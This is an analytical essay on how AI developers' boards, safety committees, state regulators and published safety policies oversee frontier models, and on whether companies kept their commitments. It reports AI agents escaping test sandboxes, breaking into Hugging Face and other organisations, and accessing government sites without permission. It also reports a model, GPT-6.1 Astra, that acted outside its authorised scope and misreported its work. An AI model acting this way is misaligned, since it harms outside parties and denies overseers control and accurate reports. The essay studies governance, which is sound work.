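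OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving its "Superalignment" team, which studied how to control much more capable AI (Fortune, 2024). The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days. Altman was originally a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

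IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that can cut off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built it into the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having its own off switch. A director's order to stop would still take much longer, because someone would first have to tell the director about the problem.

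### The preparedness team

Until July 2026, one OpenAI team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

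Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and they differ mainly in whether they call this arrangement a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. Warnings can pile up unread in a central safety team, while experts who work beside the engineers can raise a problem before the design is finished. TNW objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The change also makes it harder for directors to ask about the risks. Before July, the committee could summon the head of one team that worked only on the policy's worst cases. Now it must combine accounts from several leaders or rely on Jain to do so.

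### Staff who object

An employee who thinks the company is breaking its policy may be the only person able to tell the board. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to at least one director. The company must investigate, record what it finds, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it considers unfounded. If the updates could leave those out, managers might dismiss an awkward complaint without any director hearing of it.

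California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to have a similar channel. Employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents must be able to report a catastrophic danger anonymously. The company must give whoever made the report monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on the company's own policy or on general whistleblower law.

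Staff can also go public, unless they have signed away the right to. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the agreements. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Its policy now forbids any such clause that could discourage current or former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns, and allows anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause to disclose that it exists. Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, so an employee can say that a release was reckless but may not be free to publish the test results that support the claim.

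All these channels depend on somebody complaining. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), argues that developers need people whose job is to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. In large companies, the teams that build a product manage its risks first, and specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors then check whether both groups are doing what they claim. The auditors report to the board, so the executives whose work they examine can't quietly suppress their findings.

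Schuett expects internal auditors to find weak risk-management practices, give directors more accurate information, and receive reports from whistleblowers. They wouldn't have to decide whether a model could help build a weapon. At OpenAI, for example, auditors could have compared the list of tasks staff believed they were monitoring with a list of everything running on the company's computers. That might have exposed the monitoring gaps before July.

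Auditors who work for a company may still go easy on it, and a board that doesn't want bad news will get little from them. Few auditors understand how AI models are trained. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step because other industries already know how to do it. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the policies of seven out of twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't commit to having the reviewers report to the board.

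### Founders who control the votes

At the other large developers, one or two founders can usually replace the directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned the review of its response plans to councils of the company's own people, which could include one on AGI safety. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock. Meta directors who blocked a model against his wishes could expect to lose their seats at the next annual meeting.

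Zuckerberg's control has also made it hard for shareholders to press Meta on safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware case law on directors doesn't govern its board.

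### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law governs the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its rule on oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any such system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it provides. A plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not merely that they were careless.

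*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a board could fail at the first step. Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. The court called food safety "mission critical" for the company and let the suit go ahead. Blue Bell argued that government inspectors had visited its plants, but the court said inspections were no substitute for the board's own effort to stay informed.

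The *Boeing* case of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The judge let the suit proceed because shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent of the contaminated ice cream in *Marchand* is a model that escapes its controls or helps someone build a weapon. After *Marchand* and *Boeing*, a developer whose board had no system for hearing about such dangers would be taking a serious legal risk. But a committee that meets regularly, reads reports and keeps minutes is usually a strong defence, even if it approves everything it sees. The cases therefore give a company good reason to create a safety committee, but much less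 reason to ensure that the committee is willing to stop a release.

The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Only shareholders can bring one, and they do so on the company's behalf, so someone harmed by a model would usually have no standing. Shareholders must generally show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue its own members. They need internal documents to prove what the directors knew, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can usually demand. The money from a successful suit normally goes to the company. Cases that survive the early stages tend to settle. One about privacy at Meta settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial.

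The duty is also mainly about preventing illegal conduct. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages, because taking a bad business risk isn't the same as allowing illegal conduct. Directors would probably get similar protection for a reckless but legal model release. But if a statute requires the company to follow its own framework, a breach may be illegal, and directors who knowingly allowed it would be easier to sue.

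### What public-benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding documents. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore give up profit for safety without having to argue that shareholders will eventually gain financially.

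The status does more to permit caution than to require it. The law treats directors as having met the duty if their decision was informed, they had no personal conflict, and a sensible person could approve it. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty. Before a company's shares are listed on an exchange, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's share sale, which would make a 2% stake worth about $30 billion. After listing, a stake worth $2 million is enough, so many more investors could sue. They would still have to overcome the same lenient test, and an investor might just as easily sue because Anthropic had been too careful.

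A company can also give the status up. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its own public-benefit status the year before.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, which two state governments required. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to satisfy themselves that its restructuring in October 2025 would not divert charitable assets. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on the use of those assets, on safety, and on keeping the company in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out detailed conditions:

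- On safety and security, the directors of the operating company may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of its shareholders.
- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
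- The committee's chair can't sit on the operating company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must not sit on the operating company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the mission condition is stricter for OpenAI's directors than Delaware's ordinary rule is for Anthropic's, who must still weigh shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The power to halt releases is also stronger than anything in OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, which describes the committee's role as oversight. OpenAI can rewrite its own policy, but it would have to explain itself to a state government if it weakened these conditions.

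The fifth condition has a weakness. If only two of the Foundation's directors sit outside the operating company's board, all the others can serve on both boards. Most of the people responsible for disciplining the operating company's directors could then be those same directors.

### What boards know, and whom they answer to

A board can stop a dangerous model only if it hears about the danger, understands it, is willing to act, and has the authority to do so. Directors depend on executives for most of their information. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found that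 the panel had approved only one.

Sometimes the executives don't know what is happening either. In November 2026, California sued the Foundation and the operating company over the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).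 No court has ruled on these claims. But if the complaint is right about how OpenAI found out, the Safety and Security Committee could not have used its power to intervene during the attack, because nobody at the company could have told it about the attack.

The expertise of safety committee members varies a lot. Kolter studies the safety and robustness of machine learning, so he can question a technical argument himself. The members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience running a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, which few people in AI have. But neither man is an AI researcher, and they would need independent advice to challenge Anthropic's scientists.

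Kahn (2026) reported that Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the Trust in October. A physicist can follow a quantitative argument, but Mowshowitz still thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. His description seems fair, since the Trust mostly picks directors. That focus would be more worrying if the Trust had to judge a marginal-risk case within a few days, since the policy gives it a veto in such cases.

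Anthropic's trustees are more independent than most directors, because they have no financial stake and choose their own successors. But the company uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee, which gives her a say in who oversees her and her brother. At OpenAI, the larger concern is the possible overlap between the two boards.

Any board can order its company to stop a model, and OpenAI's committee has written authority to stop releases. It is less clear whether a board can enforce such an order when the people who build the models want to continue.

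### November 2023

OpenAI's board tested its formal power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. OpenAI was then controlled by a charity, whose directors owed no duty to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his position as chair and then resigned. Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to do this.

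The directors gave staff and investors almost no explanation for dismissing Altman. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director three days earlier, also signed. Many employees stood to lose money too, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

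Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. If they had held out, they would have kept control of a company that might have had hardly any employees. Microsoft's offer was decisive because it made the staff's threat to leave believable. Staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, with the computing power to do it, outside the reach of OpenAI's charitable mission.

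The case is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a model on safety grounds. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had come from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Delaying one model would also threaten employees much less than losing their chief executive and possibly their company. A board that explained its reasons and found allies among the staff beforehand might have done better even in 2023. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departed director, were more pessimistic. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

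A board that wanted to stop a model would therefore need the support of much of the staff. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust by voting, without threatening to quit. But employees don't always side with executives against caution. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

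No board of a frontier developer is publicly known to have blocked a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain, the head of safety, on why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, and does not attribute any part of the decision to directors. Boards may matter more than this record suggests, because an executive who expects the board to refuse a release may never propose it. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has stopped several models or approved them all.

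## Have the policies held when they were costly?

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns an older and looser pledge than the safety policies. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, protect model weights, label AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined how well all sixteen had kept their commitments.

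The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the commitments' wording, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the condition. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

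The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero, and 34% on paying outsiders to report flaws. They did best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92%, but many got full marks because they don't make audio or images.

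The scores are only weak evidence that companies keep the promises that demand least of them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which is also good marketing, whereas only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. But a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights, so one that scored zero may have had excellent security that it never described. Some scores are probably too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

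The White House commitments also contain no threshold at which a company must hold back a model, so the study couldn't observe a company choosing between its promise and a release. The study doesn't show which practices the companies would have followed without the pledge, either. Answering those questions requires looking at individual cases and judging each against the text in force when it happened.

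### A policy in force, and a breach anyway

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had had a safety policy since December 2023, and the April 2025 version was in force. In that version's entry on "High" hacking ability, OpenAI had warned that a model with this ability that could also act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would leave OpenAI less able to track and reduce all its other risks.

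OpenAI had other lapses besides the one in July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also apologised to Australia after its models accessed government websites without permission in June.

A breach like this can happen because nobody followed the policy or because following it wasn't enough. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) draws this distinction for organisations in general. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the rule faithfully, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that the second problem was becoming more common, because outside scrutiny pushes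 organisations to show that they are following procedures, and procedures are easier to document than results.

On the published evidence, the July breach looks more like means-ends decoupling. OpenAI's policy tied its safeguards against misuse and misalignment to deployment and didn't clearly extend them to evaluations. Based on tests it ran after the breach, OpenAI has said that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate protections, but its policy didn't clearly require them where the agents were running.

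That account comes from OpenAI, and it is fairly convenient for the company. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, which would be closer to a failure to follow its own safety procedures. The right fix depends on which account is correct. Stricter enforcement helps when staff ignore a rule, but it would have achieved little in July if the rule didn't cover the activity that went wrong.

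### OpenAI's August pause

The breach came shortly before the clearest examples of restraint by frontier developers. The table sets out four cases from August and September 2026.

| Case | What the company held back | Did its policy require this? | What preceded it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Partly | The July breach and Astra's test results | Research delays and extra computing |
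| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, for 11 days | No, only a review | An agent's escape to the internet | Lost time against rivals |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October release | Unclear | Poor results in alignment tests | A product upgrade |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking evaluations and some training environments | Apparently not | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks of some research |

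OpenAI's pause in August is the closest example of a policy operating as written, because the company's 2025 policy required a halt at the "Critical" threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune cited that commitment when it reported the pause, and said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

The dates fit the policy less well. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the rule about halting clearly applied, but most of the halting had already ended.

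OpenAI can reasonably reply that the policy lets development continue once adequate safeguards have been specified, and that it had new requirements in place before the large run resumed. But it wrote those requirements itself, in a few weeks. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed and then met that standard, or set the standard at what it could manage by the end of August.

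OpenAI has also given slightly different reasons for the pause. Its August announcement cited both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. That day, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it described the two-week pause as coming after that incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Sam Altman told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident. He said that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than the company expected.

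OpenAI was also under political pressure. American lawmakers were calling for new controls on AI models, and *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in connection with the Astra announcement. An accident, worrying test results and a possible law all came within weeks of each other, so OpenAI might well have paused even without a written policy.

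The policy's influence is clearer in a smaller decision. OpenAI's August monitoring rules were stricter for Astra than for its other strong models. OpenAI added the extra requirement when it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and Astra had played no part in the July attack. The attack therefore explains the general rules, but the Critical threshold more likely explains the extra requirement for Astra. A careful company with no thresholds might also have monitored the model that was best at hacking more closely.

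OpenAI says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published the total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is a small amount for a frontier developer. The extra monitoring probably costs more over time, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it.

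The pause was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It stopped reinforcement learning only on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer, but Astra still went on sale on 3 September. The August case is therefore evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but it gives little evidence of whether the company would accept a delay of months, which could let a rival overtake it.

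### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Under the operating rules that OpenAI had published a month before, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and this alert came well within that time. For the most serious alerts, staff also had to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours late. The published times suggest that people reacted more slowly than the monitoring did, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke its rules. Staff may have cut off the agent before they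 stopped the whole run, or the system may have given the alert a lower priority.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its 2025 policy required much less. If OpenAI found reasonable evidence that its safeguards weren't working as expected, it had to check the evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards", which it could have done while training continued.

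The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to get out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore improved security, but the environments OpenAI had spent August hardening were still open to attack in late September.

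This was a larger sacrifice than the August pause because it covered more of OpenAI's work. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI, in its later proposal for shared capability limits, cited the pause as a case of putting safety first despite losing ground to competitors. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI was also asking its rivals to accept limits, which gave it a reason to stress how much it had given up.

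The September pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that its written policy binds it, because the policy required only a review.

### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra differs because its problems showed up in tests before release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One improvement was that the model was less likely to give up when a task got hard. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one less likely to do something unauthorised.

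OpenAI's 2025 policy doesn't settle whether the company was allowed to release GPT-6.1 Astra. For a Critical model, safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The policy lists several arguments for showing this. One is that the model reliably follows instructions, which GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not. Another is that people and monitoring software would catch a dangerous action in time. OpenAI already monitored customers' use of the previous Astra, so executives determined to launch could have argued that monitoring made up for the weaker alignment. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models the company ships, but the policy doesn't define how aligned a model must be.

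OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But the model's faults would also have made it a worse product, since few businesses want an agent that acts without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI could keep selling the previous Astra in the meantime. News of the decision to hold the model back came eight days after the September escape, when another accident would have been especially damaging.

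Even so, this case is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to act on tests than either pause is. The company gave up a release it had scheduled for the following month, though no accident with this model had forced it to. A company that treated its alignment tests as a formality would probably have shipped the model with a warning.

A Critical rating doesn't by itself keep a model off the market, but it can restrict who may buy the model and on what terms. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux's core software, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI offered it only to a small group of vetted customers. This is compatible with the 2025 policy, which accepts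 limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

### Anthropic's pause

In the same summer, Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency had reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

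Anthropic's July policy did not clearly require either step, because it has no threshold for hacking and its promises of delay depend on what competitors are doing. It is also hard to estimate how much Anthropic gave up, because it continued with other training.

OpenAI's policy contained a rule about halting development over hacking ability and Anthropic's did not, yet both companies paused risky work within weeks of discovering that their models had attacked outsiders. This suggests that the accidents did more to cause the pauses than the wording of either policy did. Two companies are far too few to prove this, and the policies may have helped in less visible ways, for instance by giving both companies staff who knew how to assess the danger and had the standing to demand a pause.

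### Late reports and missing ones

The failures on record mostly involve commitments that would have taken much smaller sacrifices to keep. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it didn't plan to write one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

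Whether these were breaches depends on the wording of each commitment. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. In the Seoul text, companies commit to transparency about how they carry out their safety frameworks, but there is no deadline for each model. OpenAI adopted the second version of its Preparedness Framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. In that version, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", so it could still avoid publishing by deciding that a deployment wasn't major.

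A missing report doesn't make a model more dangerous if the company ran the tests. But writing one is much easier than halting a training run. If a company doesn't delay a launch by a few weeks to finish a report, outsiders have some reason to doubt that it would cancel a launch.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The pledge was outside OpenAI's safety policy, but keeping it meant giving the team a scarce resource that product teams also wanted.

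### Breaches, admitted and alleged

Most of the breaches that companies have admitted were also minor. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally let some models' written reasoning affect their training rewards, and *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* treats the disclosure as a sign of more mature safety practice. That reading is generous, but it has some merit, because only a company that checks its own training can find such a mistake. If critics treat each admission as proof of bad faith, companies will check less.

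The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a longer list of alleged violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's cases against four companies. The cases vary a lot in strength.

xAI published a full safety policy in August 2025, six months after its deadline. Gallagher reads the policy as barring the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply, because this was a coding model.

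If the policy contained no exception for coding models, this is a clear case of policy-practice decoupling, because xAI set a numerical limit and then released a model that missed it. The excuse that it was a coding model is also weak. Gallagher points out that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That might reflect real improvement, but one would also expect a score so close to the limit if the company trained the model only until it passed.

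The case against Google is less clear. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson first said that the updated mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. Google later said that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

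Google's first answer is hard to accept as a reading of the rule, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, whatever the underlying model is called. The second answer may be a complete defence, because the rule as Gallagher quotes it requires Google to evaluate the model but doesn't require it to publish the results. If Google ran the tests before launch, it followed its policy, but the public had no way to know. Gallagher's inference about the newer model is reasonable but unconfirmed.

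The complaint against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex and depends on a sentence that OpenAI calls ambiguous. The complaint against Anthropic is that it rewrote its policy and prepared a weaker document for regulators. Those may be serious faults, but a company doesn't violate its current policy by replacing it. Gallagher concludes more broadly that companies seem to set aside safety commitments whenever those commitments conflict with releasing a model. The xAI case supports this and the Google case might. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, is a counterexample.

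There have probably been failures beyond those admitted or alleged. Outsiders can notice a missing report or a published score above a published limit, but not a test that staff cut short or a borderline result that executives decided to read favourably. Restraint can stay hidden too, since a company may abandon a dangerous project before anyone outside hears of it. But companies have much more reason to publicise restraint than lapses, so the public record more likely overstates than understates how well they have kept to their policies.

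### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary safety rules for long enough to measure the results. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted in the late 1980s. The industry feared public anger and stricter laws after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The association required its members to accept principles and codes of management practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

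In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than non-members. American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, whether or not their owners had joined, and King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with those expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

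Members started out polluting more than comparable companies, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that membership improved a company's reputation whatever it actually did, because the association had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short. The companies with the worst records had the most to gain from membership. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger similarly found that members' factories polluted more than they would have done outside the programme.

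AI developers have the same incentive, because they get some credit for publishing even a thin safety policy. The first draft that xAI published, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The Seoul commitments had no explicit sanctions either. Several of the companies that have signed pledges have the riskiest models, because those models are the most capable.

The comparison with Responsible Care is weaker in other ways. Chemical companies adopted industry-wide codes, whereas each AI developer writes and publishes its own policy, so critics can hold it to specific wording. Some AI policies also tie a described ability to a decision about a particular model. Responsible Care mostly governed how companies managed operations and didn't cap what a factory could release, so a company could follow the codes and still pollute heavily, another example of Bromley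 and Powell's means-ends decoupling. A safety policy with a firm threshold could do better if the developer follows it.

Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. Their study covered thousands of factories, many of them outside the programme, while there are only about a dozen frontier developers and nearly all have a policy. Pollution also happens every day and varies by degree, but the disasters that safety policies address are rare or have never happened. Most importantly, King and Lenox had figures that the law required both members and non-members to report. OpenAI's count of more than 100 affected organisations, by contrast, comes from a review of its own agents' activity. A developer that never looked for such incidents would report none and would look safer in a simple comparison.

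## Why do companies rewrite their own rules?

A frontier developer that finds one of its rules too expensive can change the rule instead of breaking it. How strongly the rule binds the company therefore depends on how much it would cost to amend. Suppose a company that cares only about money would gain $1 billion by releasing a model that its policy forbids. If amending the policy would cost $100 million in lost trust, departing staff and management time, the company will amend it and release the model. It will keep the rule only if amending it would cost more than $1 billion. Clear wording raises that cost, because outsiders notice when a company deletes a clear rule, but perhaps not by enough.

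A policy that nobody could amend could become outdated as the technology changed. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could run code and operate computers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. This aim is sensible, but the company that wants a change usually also decides whether its reasons are good.

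### Who can amend a policy

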